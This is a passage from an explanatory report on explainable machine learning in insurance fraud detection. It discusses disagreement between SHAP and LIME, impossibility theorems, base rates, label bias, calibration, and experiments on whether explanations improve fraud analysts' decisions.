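Different methods can also disagree about the same model and the same case. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and proposed ways to measure it. It began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom said they often encountered disagreement. One participant had seen two explanations of a rejected loan, the first counting a bankruptcy towards the rejection and the second counting it against. The participant would trust the prediction only with the first explanation, judging by which was more plausible rather than which was faithful to the model.

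The measures compare the top features of two explanations. Suppose SHAP's top three for a claim are a late report, a missing police report and a high amount, all of which raise the score. LIME's top three are the missing police report, the late report and a new policy, but in LIME's explanation the late report lowers the score. Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is zero because neither shared feature has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement is 1/3 because only the missing police report has the same sign in both.

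The researchers then applied six methods to a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set on 4,937 defendants' risk of reoffending. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to order the features in opposite ways. The methods agreed more on the top five features, but the data have only seven features, so any two methods must share at least three of their top five. The methods disagreed more on a data set of German loans with 20 features.

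Explanation methods can disagree and still be correct if they measure different things, so these results don't show that most of the explanations were wrong. Four of the six methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the score changes at a given point. Suppose each day of delay adds 0.01 to the score, and a claim has exactly the average delay. A gradient of 0.01 and a SHAP value of zero are then both correct, because SHAP measures the delay's effect relative to the average. This may also be why SHAP and LIME disagreed about missing witnesses in Laine's motor claims. Three methods also disagreed about the fraud model at Achmea.

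Disagreement is more worrying when two methods estimate the same quantity. Uddin and Aziz explained their LSTM with DeepExplainer and Kernel SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, but the two feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. Unless the methods used different background data, at least one must have estimated the values poorly.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better software can't remove some of these limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one such limit for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

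The theorem is about using attributions to predict how a small change to a feature would affect the score, such as whether a slightly longer delay would raise or lower it. It assumes that the feature is continuous, that some background cases lie outside the range of the small change, and that the type of model can take almost any shape, as neural networks can. Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attributions can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

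Suppose a model's only feature is the delay in days, and it gives a score of 0.40 to a claim with a delay of 21 days, when the average score is 0.20. The delay's attribution must be 0.20, the difference between the two scores, whatever the model does at 20 or 22 days. The attribution would be the same whether the score was still rising at 21 days or had peaked at 15 days and was falling, so it doesn't show whether a slightly longer delay would raise or lower the score.

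The guarantee fails because it has to cover every model of the given type, including strange ones. SHAP may therefore do better than guessing on the models insurers actually train, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. Linear models are exempt, because their attributions reveal the weights. The scores of tree models change in steps, unlike those of the neural networks Bilodeau and colleagues had in mind, but two tree models could still differ in the same way as the two models in the example. To find out how a model responds to a change, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running it repeatedly. In the example, this would mean running it with delays of 19, 20, 22 and 23 days.

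Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit, which is that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the importance of the features in the model, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. The theorem assumes that training can produce two models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, for instance the reporting delay ahead of the invoice date. A stable ranking has to keep that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to a model that relies more on the invoice date. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof by computer.

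The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, as they acknowledge, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds and how often the order changes. They calculate that two retrained models will rank perfectly interchangeable features in different orders half the time. They suggest that income and debt-to-income ratio behave this way in credit models, but in their own simulated credit data, where these two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order changed only 8% of the time.

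### The case for exact TreeSHAP

Much of the evidence against post-hoc explanations comes from approximate methods or from changes to the model. TreeSHAP avoids both problems as long as the model stays the same. It calculates the model's Shapley values exactly for the chosen reference, so it is faithful by its own definition. Because it uses no random sampling, an auditor can reproduce an explanation years later if the insurer keeps the model, the claim and the background data. Training can be reproducible too. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of cases and features, 50 models with different seeds produced identical rankings.

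This is a good reason to prefer TreeSHAP to LIME for a tree model, but an exact result still depends on what we choose to calculate. In the invoice example, 0 and 0.171 are both exact Shapley values for the late invoice. The result also depends on the choice of reference claims, the coding of features and the scale of the score, and running the software doesn't show which choices fit the reader's question.

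Fixing the random seed doesn't keep feature rankings stable when the data change. Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models, each on a different 80% of the cases. They still found 45 unstable pairs of features, compared with 67 when the data stayed the same and XGBoost's random sampling was on. An insurer that adds new claims every quarter can therefore expect some changes in its rankings, even with a fixed seed.

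Finally, an exact Shapley value can be the wrong number for a claimant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome. In the bicycle claim, SHAP attributes 0.20 of the score to the late report, but reporting the theft on time would have lowered the score by 0.30.

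## Does an explanation show that a claim is fraudulent?

Suppose an explanation is perfectly faithful, and the model did give a claim a high score because the customer reported it late and had bought the policy recently. To conclude that the claim is probably fraudulent, a reader still has to assume that fraud is common enough for a high score to make it likely, that the fraud labels in the training data were right, and that the patterns in past claims still hold for new ones. The explanation can't support any of these assumptions, because it only describes the model.

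### Base rates

An insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 70% of the frauds and flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 4,950 | 5,650 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 94,050 | 94,350 |

The precision is 700/5,650, or about 12%, close to the 14% in the earlier example.

Before the model scores a claim, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. The model is 14 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (70% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 14 to 99. For a flagged claim to be more likely fraudulent than honest, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.71% of honest claims while still catching 70% of frauds.

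Payment fraud systems have had the same difficulty. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) cites a 2015 report that it was not uncommon for only one in five transactions declared fraudulent to actually be fraudulent.

The explanation doesn't raise these odds, because the score already reflects the late report and the recent policy. A claim handler who treats them as further evidence of fraud counts them twice. New evidence has to come from outside the model. For example, an investigator may find the same repair invoice in a stranger's claim. If this happens with 20% of flagged frauds but only 0.1% of flagged honest claims, and the model doesn't use invoices, the odds rise 200-fold to 2,800 to 99, a probability of 97%. The explanation can still tell the investigator what to check. If someone typed in the wrong accident date and the claim was actually reported on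 time, part of the reason for the flag is gone.

Researchers often test models on samples with far more fraud than an insurer sees, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Artis, Ayuso and Guillén (2002), in *Detection of Automobile Insurance Fraud With Discrete Choice Models and Misclassified Claims*, studied Spanish motor claims. Ayuso and Guillén (2003), in *El frau a l'assegurança d'automòbil*, summarise the results for 1,995 claims, half of them known frauds. The model flagged 1,077 claims, of which 777 were fraudulent, a precision of 72%. It caught 78% of the frauds but also flagged 30% of the honest claims. If only 1% of claims were fraudulent and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be below 3%, even though the model and its explanations would not have changed.

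### Similar explanations for honest and fraudulent claims

SHAP's calculation doesn't include whether a claim is fraudulent, so two claims with identical features get identical attributions, even if only one of the accidents was staged. Most false positives resemble known frauds in the features that most affect the model's score, so their explanations look similar too.

*PromoGuardian* (2025), a study of promotion abuse in online shops, examined the users its model wrongly flagged. Of these, 92% had bought the popular products that fraudsters were targeting, and 79% had made fewer than five transactions. An explanation that listed these purchases would have described the fraudsters just as well.

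Insurers also have a reason to accept many false positives. Zitouni and colleagues point out that a fraudulent claim the model misses is paid without review, while an honest claim it flags is reviewed by a person. Insurers therefore tend to set a low threshold for flagging claims.

As a remedy, they propose the second model described earlier, which learns from past flags to predict which new ones are wrong. If it kept 80% of the 700 flagged frauds and cleared 60% of the 4,950 flagged honest claims, investigators would receive 560 frauds and 1,980 honest claims, a precision of 22%. The insurer would also pay another 140 fraudulent claims.

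A higher threshold on the first model might achieve the same result. If both models use the same features, the second can only add patterns that the first failed to learn. It could learn more if it also used new information, such as what investigators found when they cleared similar claims. SHAP would explain the second model's mistakes in the same way as its correct predictions.

### Labels that reflect past investigations

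In the example so far, the insurer knows which claims are fraudulent. In practice, claims that nobody investigated have no reliable label. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) assumes that experts recognise 99% of the frauds they investigate. If so, nearly all undetected fraud is among the uninvestigated claims.

If data scientists treat uninvestigated claims as honest, a feature can become important just because investigators used to look for it. In the next example, 2% of claims are fraudulent whether customers report them late or on time. The insurer investigates half of the late claims but only 5% of the on-time ones, and finds every fraud among the claims it investigates.

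| | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Actual frauds | 20 | 180 |
| Claims investigated | 500 | 450 |
| Frauds found | 10 | 9 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 1% | 0.1% |

In the insurer's records, late claims are ten times as likely to be labeled fraudulent. A model trained on those records will give late claims higher scores, and SHAP will correctly attribute the difference to late reporting. The explanation is faithful to the model, but the pattern it shows comes from the insurer's old habit of investigating late claims.

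Training only on investigated claims would solve the problem here, since 2% of them are fraudulent in both groups, but this works only because the investigators chose claims by reporting delay alone. Claims adjusters also notice things that the data don't record, such as a customer who keeps changing his story, so the claims they pick are more often fraudulent than other claims with the same recorded features.

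*Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims* (Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen, 2007) proposes a correction for this bias. A model trained on audited claims overestimates the risk of fraud in incoming claims, because adjusters have already filtered the audited ones heavily. The correction estimates two equations together, one for the decision to audit and one for fraud, and allows unrecorded factors to influence both. The results were close to those from auditing claims at random, but somewhat unstable when the researchers changed the set of features.

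A model can also make the bias worse once the insurer uses it to choose which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers may never learn the true pattern if they always investigate the claims with the highest scores and never those with the lowest. In the example, an insurer that investigated every late claim and no others would find 20 frauds, all reported late. It would pay 180 fraudulent claims that were reported promptly, and its next model would treat prompt reporting as near-proof of honesty.

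### Estimates of undetected fraud

Artis and colleagues tried to estimate how many fraudulent claims the Spanish insurer had recorded as honest. They assumed that the probability of a fraud label is (1 − γ)F(x), where F(x) is the probability that a claim with features x is really fraudulent and γ is the share of fraudulent claims that the insurer misses. They estimated γ at 4.7%.

Later descriptions of this number differ. *Fraud Detection Using a Multinomial Logit Model With Missing Information* (Caudill, Ayuso and Guillen, 2005) reports that 5% of fraudulent claims go undetected, which matches the formula. Ayuso and Guillén describe it as 4.7% of the claims that the insurer believed to be honest. In a sample that is half fraud, both descriptions give about 49 missed frauds. But an insurer with 1,000 detected frauds among 100,000 claims would have about 49 hidden frauds under the first description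 and about 4,650 under the second. Anyone who applies the estimate to a whole portfolio therefore needs to know how the researchers sampled the honest claims.

The evidence for the estimate is also weak. Allowing for missed fraud raised the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −1,022.4 to −1,021.3. That gain isn't statistically significant by the usual likelihood-ratio test, although the reported p-value for γ is 0.043. The method can find only hidden fraud that resembles detected fraud, so it misses unusual frauds, as Ayuso and Guillén acknowledge.

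Caudill and colleagues show how to identify claims the insurer probably mislabelled. Suppose the insurer labels 4.7% of fraudulent claims honest (γ = 4.7%). If the features of a claim labelled honest imply a 90% chance of fraud, Bayes' rule gives a 30% chance that it is fraudulent. If they imply a 10% chance, the result is 0.5%. Some apparent false positives with very high scores may therefore be real frauds, in which case the model's precision is higher than measured.

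Missed fraud distorts a model more when some kinds of fraud are missed more often than others. In *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) treat unaudited Greek companies as unlabelled instead of honest. They prove that if the authorities miss the same share of fraud everywhere, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of cases doesn't change. SHAP values for those scores would shrink by the same factor, so their order would stay the same too. But in the late-report example, the insurer misses 50% of the frauds reported late and 95% of the others, so late reporting looks far more important than it is.

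The share of missed fraud is hard to estimate from the labels alone. In a simulation by Bourazas and colleagues, a third of the frauds were hidden. Their model estimated that 23% were hidden, with an 80% interval from 6% to 36%. Their starting assumption already averaged 24%, so the data barely changed it.

### Prediction and causation

Even with perfect labels, an attribution doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. In the Spanish data, the police had attended 19% of the honest accidents but only 3% of the fraudulent ones, and the model scored claims with police involvement much lower. Ayuso and Guillén conclude that the police deter fraud. But fraudsters may avoid calling the police, or the police may mostly attend serious accidents that are hard to fake.

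The model's attributions would be the same in all these cases, but the effects of a new policy would differ. Requiring a police report with every claim would reduce fraud if the police deter it. If fraudsters had merely been avoiding the police, some would file false reports, and a police report would become a weaker sign of honesty.

Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, compared SHAP with a causal forest, which estimates how the outcome would change if a feature changed. They trained XGBoost on 3,984 share trades by company insiders, half of them unlawful. For a company's past share returns, the SHAP values showed a mixed pattern, while the causal forest estimated that higher returns make unlawful trading less likely. The two methods agreed about the feature recording whether the insider was a company director.

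The causal forest's results are also uncertain, because they are valid only if the data include everything that influences both the feature and the outcome. Neupane and colleagues also labelled trades as unlawful by matching names with complaints from the US securities regulator. If the regulator pursues directors more readily than other insiders, the results of both methods could reflect its priorities rather than the directors' behaviour.

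An association that predicts fraud well in one portfolio may fail in another. In the Spanish data, customers reported 37% of the fraudulent claims after the legal limit of seven days, compared with 12% of the honest ones. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found the opposite in their insurer's data. Ayuso and Guillén found more fraud among younger policyholders, but note that other portfolios don't show this pattern.

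Patterns also change even when fraudsters do nothing new. In the earlier example of 1,000 late claims, 120 were fraudulent, a rate of 12%. If a storm then leads 2,000 more honest customers to report late, the rate falls to 4%. Until the insurer retrains its model, a late report adds as much to the score as before. The explanation still accurately describes how the model produced the score, even though the model is out of date.

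New kinds of fraud cause the reverse problem, because a model trained on old cases can give them low scores. The head of anti-fraud interviewed by van den Berg and colleagues wants claim handlers to report any fraud that the model scored low, so his team can check whether it is a new scheme. A faithful explanation of such a low score would list reasons to believe the customer.

### Calibration

The model's calibration, meaning how well its scores match actual fraud rates, is a better guide to whether a flag is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 12% of the claims it scores at 0.12 are fraudulent. To check this, an analyst takes claims held back from training, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with its share of fraud. Attributions can't replace this check, because they add up correctly even when the score is wrong.

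Training on extra fraud inflates a model's scores, but an analyst can correct them if the sample's fraud rate is known. Ayuso and Guillén describe a 30-year-old driver who was at fault, had basic liability cover and no police report, and gave a suspicious account. Their model puts his probability of fraud at 63%, or odds of 1.7 to 1. But half the claims in their sample were fraudulent. If the true rate were 1%, the odds would be 1.7 to 99, a probability of about 1.7%. The suspicious account would still be a reason for the score, but the driver would almost certainly be honest.

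Calibration also depends on the labels. If an insurer misses half of all frauds, scores that match its records perfectly are half as high as they should be. Even when the labels are right, an investigator can't tell from a score of 0.12 which 12 of 100 similar claims are fraudulent.

### Uncertainty estimates

A score can also come with an estimate of its uncertainty. Salem et al. (2025), in *From prediction to trust*, tested this with neural networks on the 15,420 motor claims described earlier. They measured uncertainty in three ways. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, was to score each claim 300 times while randomly switching off parts of a network. The second was to train 50 networks and compare their scores, and the third combined the two. They repeated the experiment after adding copies of frauds to the training data, and again with artificial frauds made by SMOTE.

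Salem et al. report that resampling raised uncertainty by 65% to 299% and that the increase was strongly linked to the model's errors. Before resampling, correct and incorrect predictions were similarly uncertain. Afterwards, the incorrect ones tended to be more uncertain, especially with the combined method and SMOTE. If this holds more widely, an insurer could send uncertain cases to a person to review.

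However, the figures of 65% and 299% match the increase in how much scores varied between claims of the same class, which doesn't measure uncertainty about individual claims. With the combined method, the standard deviation of the honest claims' scores rose from 0.069 to 0.275, an increase of 299%. Scores can vary this way without any uncertainty about each claim. For example, if a model always gave half the claims a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 even though no claim's score was uncertain.

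Resampling also made the scores too high. The original models' average scores were close to the file's fraud rate of 6%. After resampling, the averages implied by the per-class results were 12% to 25%, two to four times the true rate. Salem et al. write that the uncertainty estimates still need a formal calibration analysis.

The evidence that uncertainty helps identify errors comes mainly from plots. Some of the link may arise because claims near the threshold are easy to misclassify and their scores have more room to vary than scores close to 0 or 1. Many predictions marked as uncertain were correct, and Salem et al. advise against relying on the uncertainty estimate alone.

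They also scored one fraudulent claim with three versions of the model. The table shows the claim's average score and the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Training data | Average score | Standard deviation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 0.055 | Wrong |
| Copied frauds added | 0.273 | 0.343 | Wrong |
| Artificial frauds added | 0.748 | 0.177 | Right |

The original model was wrong despite its low uncertainty, so low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct prediction. The SHAP explanations also differed between the three models, and an investigator could not tell from them which model to believe.

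These methods mostly measure uncertainty about the score. More data and better models can reduce that uncertainty, but they can't remove the uncertainty that remains when honest and fraudulent claims have the same recorded features. If fifty networks all gave a claim a 12% chance of being fraudulent, their agreement would make that estimate more credible, but the claim would still probably be honest.

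A reviewer can check a flagged claim more directly by looking at the outcomes of similar claims. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) proposes showing the reviewer the most similar past cases, along with their true outcomes. If only 3 of the 25 most similar claims were fraudulent, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the flag, however convincing the attributions look. The method assumes that the true outcomes are known, and the paper recommends marking cases that are unverified. At an insurer that investigates fewer than 1% of its claims, most of the similar cases could be unverified.

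## Do explanations help investigators decide better?

Fraud experts can be quick to accept an explanation without checking it. Collaris and colleagues found this when they showed their two dashboards to five fraud experts at the Dutch insurer Achmea.

Achmea's sick leave data covered about 40,000 policies, of which only 129 had a fraud label. The company estimated that up to 5% of its policies were fraudulent. If 5% of the sick leave policies were, the labels covered only about one fraud in fifteen. The model used 49 features and got 27.7% of cases wrong when Achmea tested the trees on cases they hadn't trained on. Across 40,000 policies that would mean about 11,000 mistakes, although the error rate may come from a more balanced sample. The staff therefore had good reason to question the model's fraud predictions.

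The five experts called the dashboards highly useful for understanding cases faster. The three explanation methods behind the dashboards differed on which features were important, but neither the fraud team nor the insurer's data scientists questioned the explanations, even when the researchers prodded them to. Collaris and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well we understand the way something works.

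The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. In one example from the project, missing sickness lengths were filled in with a placeholder such as 9999, which could produce a rule that a case is suspicious if the sickness lasted less than 50 years. The rule only separates recorded lengths from missing ones, but someone who trusts every explanation might think it describes how sick employees behave.

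Collaris and colleagues write that the dashboards dramatically sped up the search for fraud, but they report no times and didn't compare decisions made with and without the explanations. The experts praised the explanations, but they would apparently have praised wrong ones too, so their praise can't replace such a comparison.

### The comparison that matters

A fair test of explanations compares people who see a score and its explanation with people who see only the score. In an earlier medical study of SHAP, five anaesthetists were better at predicting low blood oxygen during surgery when they had help from a model with explanations. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* that the study compared the explained model with no model. The whole improvement could therefore have come from the model's predictions.

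Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, isolated the effect of explanations by asking people to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP values. The SHAP values influenced how participants reasoned but didn't significantly improve their performance, and the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

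### Two experiments with payment fraud analysts

The most realistic experiments come from online payments. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's system handles clear cases automatically, so the analysts see only payments with middling fraud scores. Each explanation listed six features, marked red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

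The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent. They first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation. TreeInterpreter follows a case's path through each tree.

| Shown to the analysts | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
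| Details and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 s |

The analysts were faster but less accurate when they saw the score. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy, with SHAP restoring about nine of the 11 percentage points, but none of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The analysts were still most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation.

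Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then ran a more realistic version with the same analysts and retailer. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% among reviewed payments and used 500 payments in each condition. The analysts could now refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work.

The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If the analysts did equally well with these, any benefit of the real explanations would have to come from seeing an explanation at all, not from its content.

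The researchers measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the retailer, instead of relying on accuracy. They estimated that an honest payment of $100 is worth $400, because the customer is likely to spend another $300 later. Refusing it costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, which allows for fees, penalties and the fraudsters it might attract.

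For example, suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, one of them fraudulent. If she refuses one honest payment and approves the fraudulent one, the retailer loses $380 out of a possible $3,600, so the regret is 10.6%.

| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Referred | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s |
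| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s |

The score cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. These times include ten minutes for every referred payment, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer referrals rather than faster reviews. Accuracy rose from 77% to 82% because the analysts refused fewer legitimate payments. But they caught hardly any more fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake, so the regret barely changed.

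Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, the regret from approving them all would have been about 13%.

The explanations brought no measurable improvement over the score alone. Regret was slightly higher with all three methods, although the differences could be due to chance. The analysts also caught a smaller share of the frauds, but with only about 75 frauds in each condition, this too could be chance. The clearest effect was slower decisions, with SHAP adding 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter 14. Both delays were statistically significant.

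### Why the two studies differ

Jesus and colleagues report that explanations gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy over the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study found a significant gain from explanations. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, since neither found that explanations reliably improved decisions.

The two studies found opposite effects for the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 and raised it by almost six in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the artificial fraud rate may have confused the analysts in 2021. People used to seeing 15% fraud will approve too many payments when half are fraudulent, and the analysts did approve about three-quarters of them.

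This explains why accuracy was low in all the 2021 conditions, but not why it fell when the analysts saw the score. If we apply their 2021 error rates to payments with 15% fraud, accuracy still falls from 77% to 72% when they see the score. With the score, the analysts refused more legitimate payments in 2021 but fewer in 2022.

Much of this may be due to chance. Each of the first two conditions in 2021 had only about 100 honest payments, so the rise in refusals from 16% to 20% amounts to about four payments. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. By 2022, the analysts also had more practice with scores and could refer the payments they were unsure about.

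The order of the conditions is a weakness of both studies. The analysts always saw the details first, then the scores and then the explanations, so practice may have made them faster by the time the scores appeared. In the 2022 study, SHAP came first among the explanation methods and the placebos came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations, which would make SHAP look slower than it is.

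Three analysts are also too few to represent their profession, though no others were available for this work. They received no feedback on their decisions, so they couldn't learn when an explanation was useful. They also saw only payments that the model couldn't classify confidently. The results give good reason not to assume that explanations help, but they don't rule out the possibility.

### Confidence without better decisions

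The analysts in the 2022 study felt surer with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments when they saw the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. The analysts were most confident with LIME, but it also had the highest regret of all seven conditions.

The analysts' opinions also changed over time. In 2021, the same three analysts liked LIME least. Jesus and colleagues thought this was because its explanations were repetitive, since one feature appeared in 90% of them. A year later, the analysts rated the information they received with LIME higher than with either of the other methods.

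The participants did notice that the placebo explanations, which were random or irrelevant, were poor. Their confidence fell back to about the level it had with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had no explanation, although they still had the same details. Yet their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations, which didn't help them find more fraud.

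One possible reason is that the model relies on the same warning signs as the analysts. An explanation then repeats what they would have noticed and gives them more to read. In interviews after the experiment, one analyst reported working faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked each one. They wanted an easy way to compare an explanation with the rest of the data, and to know how accurate similar explanations had been.

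### From payments to insurance claims

An insurance claim takes longer to assess than a payment. The analysts decided within about a minute, using the information on their screens, whereas a claim handler can ask the customer for an invoice and an investigator has to gather evidence. An extra 16 seconds would hardly matter to either. The content of the explanation could matter more, because the lead it provides might save or waste hours of work.

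The analysts' work most closely resembles the handler's decision whether to clear a claim or pass it to an investigator. Insurers should be cautious about expecting explanations to speed up this step. The experiments are less informative about the investigation that follows, since the analysts couldn't collect new evidence.

A wrong refusal also has different consequences in insurance. A shopper whose payment is refused can often use another card, and the researchers put the chance of this at 50%. The driver with the scraped car can't take her claim to another insurer. An insurer that measured only its own lost revenue would leave out most of the harm a wrong refusal does to her.

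### Showing or withholding the reasons

Dutch insurers have reached opposite conclusions about what to show their staff. One company that van den Berg and colleagues interviewed gives its claim handlers short, plain-language reasons to direct their attention, for instance to a bank account that already appeared in another policyholder's claim.

Another company uses the model's score to decide which cases to investigate first, but doesn't show its investigators the factors behind the score. Its ethicist said the investigators start with "a clean slate", because a list of suspicious factors could colour their judgement. As the ethicist acknowledged, withholding the reasons removes only part of the bias, because the investigators still know that the system has marked the file as possible fraud.

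Investigators can also develop tunnel vision without a model. The head of anti-fraud at the first company said some investigators "keep on digging" for something that might indicate fraud, and hoped data would help them consider information they would otherwise overlook. The same explanation could therefore lead some investigators to consider more information and others to consider less.

Whether an explanation helps probably depends on whether the claims handler can check the reason it gives. If he learns that a bank account appears in someone else's claim, he can look up that claim and may be able to clear both customers by finding that they are married. But if he learns that the claimant is young and her policy is new, he has nothing to check and may simply become more suspicious. An insurer could show staff only the reasons they can check.

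The interviewees worried that investigators might trust a model too little or too much. The chief analytics officer at the first company expected staff with more than 20 years in the job to ask why they should trust a model, and recommended involving them early in its development. But the officer also valued their distrust, because their objections can reveal faults in the model, and didn't want investigators to rely on it "just because the model says so".

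Neither company provides measurements of how its approach affects decisions. To compare the two approaches, an insurer could randomly choose which flagged claims come with reasons, and ask handlers to record their own view of each claim before seeing any reasons. It could then count how often the reasons changed a handler's mind and check whether those changes led to better decisions.

### The average effect of explanations

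Research outside insurance also suggests that adding an explanation to a model's prediction helps people only a little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between two answers. People who received a prediction with an explanation did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's results vary). They did better than people who received only the prediction by just 0.09 standard deviations.

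If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were ten percentage points, showing them both the prediction and the explanation would raise their accuracy by about five points. The explanation would account for about one of those points.

Even this may overstate the benefit, because the gain from explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Explanations that attribute a prediction to features had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could be due to chance, so an insurer has little reason to prefer one type.

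The results behind the average also varied a lot between studies, and an explanation might work well for one task and badly for another. Haag counted only correct answers, so the analysis can't show whether explanations save time or help people learn. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the payment fraud analysts did. The two bodies of evidence are therefore largely separate, and both suggest a small benefit at most.

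### Trust and over-reliance

An average gain near zero can result from two opposite effects. An explanation may lead some people to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, and others to accept wrong advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance. It is a particular danger with fraud flags because most flagged claims are honest, so a handler who relies too much on the flags will treat honest customers as suspects.

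*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens. The researchers recruited 200 people online and asked them to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system gave them advice, and about half the participants also saw SHAP explanations for it. The system was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it give wrong advice.

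The researchers then looked at how often people gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which by itself was linked to fewer such mistakes. But people who found the system more transparent also believed more strongly in its competence and held it more responsible for the outcome, which was linked to more of them. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own errors by following good advice.

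The participants had no special expertise, and they answered the questions about trust and responsibility only after finishing the tasks. Some may have followed the system and then described it as competent to justify their choices. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of how explanations affect people's impressions than of how those impressions affect decisions.

The finding about responsibility still matters to insurers, which emphasise that a person always makes the final decision. If an explanation makes handlers feel that the reasoning is already done, they may check the claim less carefully and contribute little of their own judgement to the decision.

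*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) similarly found that people who trusted the AI system more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when it was wrong. Their belief that they understood the system better also partly explained their over-reliance. So if an insurer's staff say in a survey that explanations have increased their trust, the insurer can't tell from this whether their decisions have improved.

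Showing investigators similar past cases may not improve their decisions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

Extra detail in an explanation can also lead people to trust a model more than they should. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people recruited online saw explanations of a biased model, with varying amounts of detailed but distracting information. As the title indicates, this information led to unjustified support for the model. A dashboard full of charts could have the same effect on a fraud team.

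### Explanations written by language models

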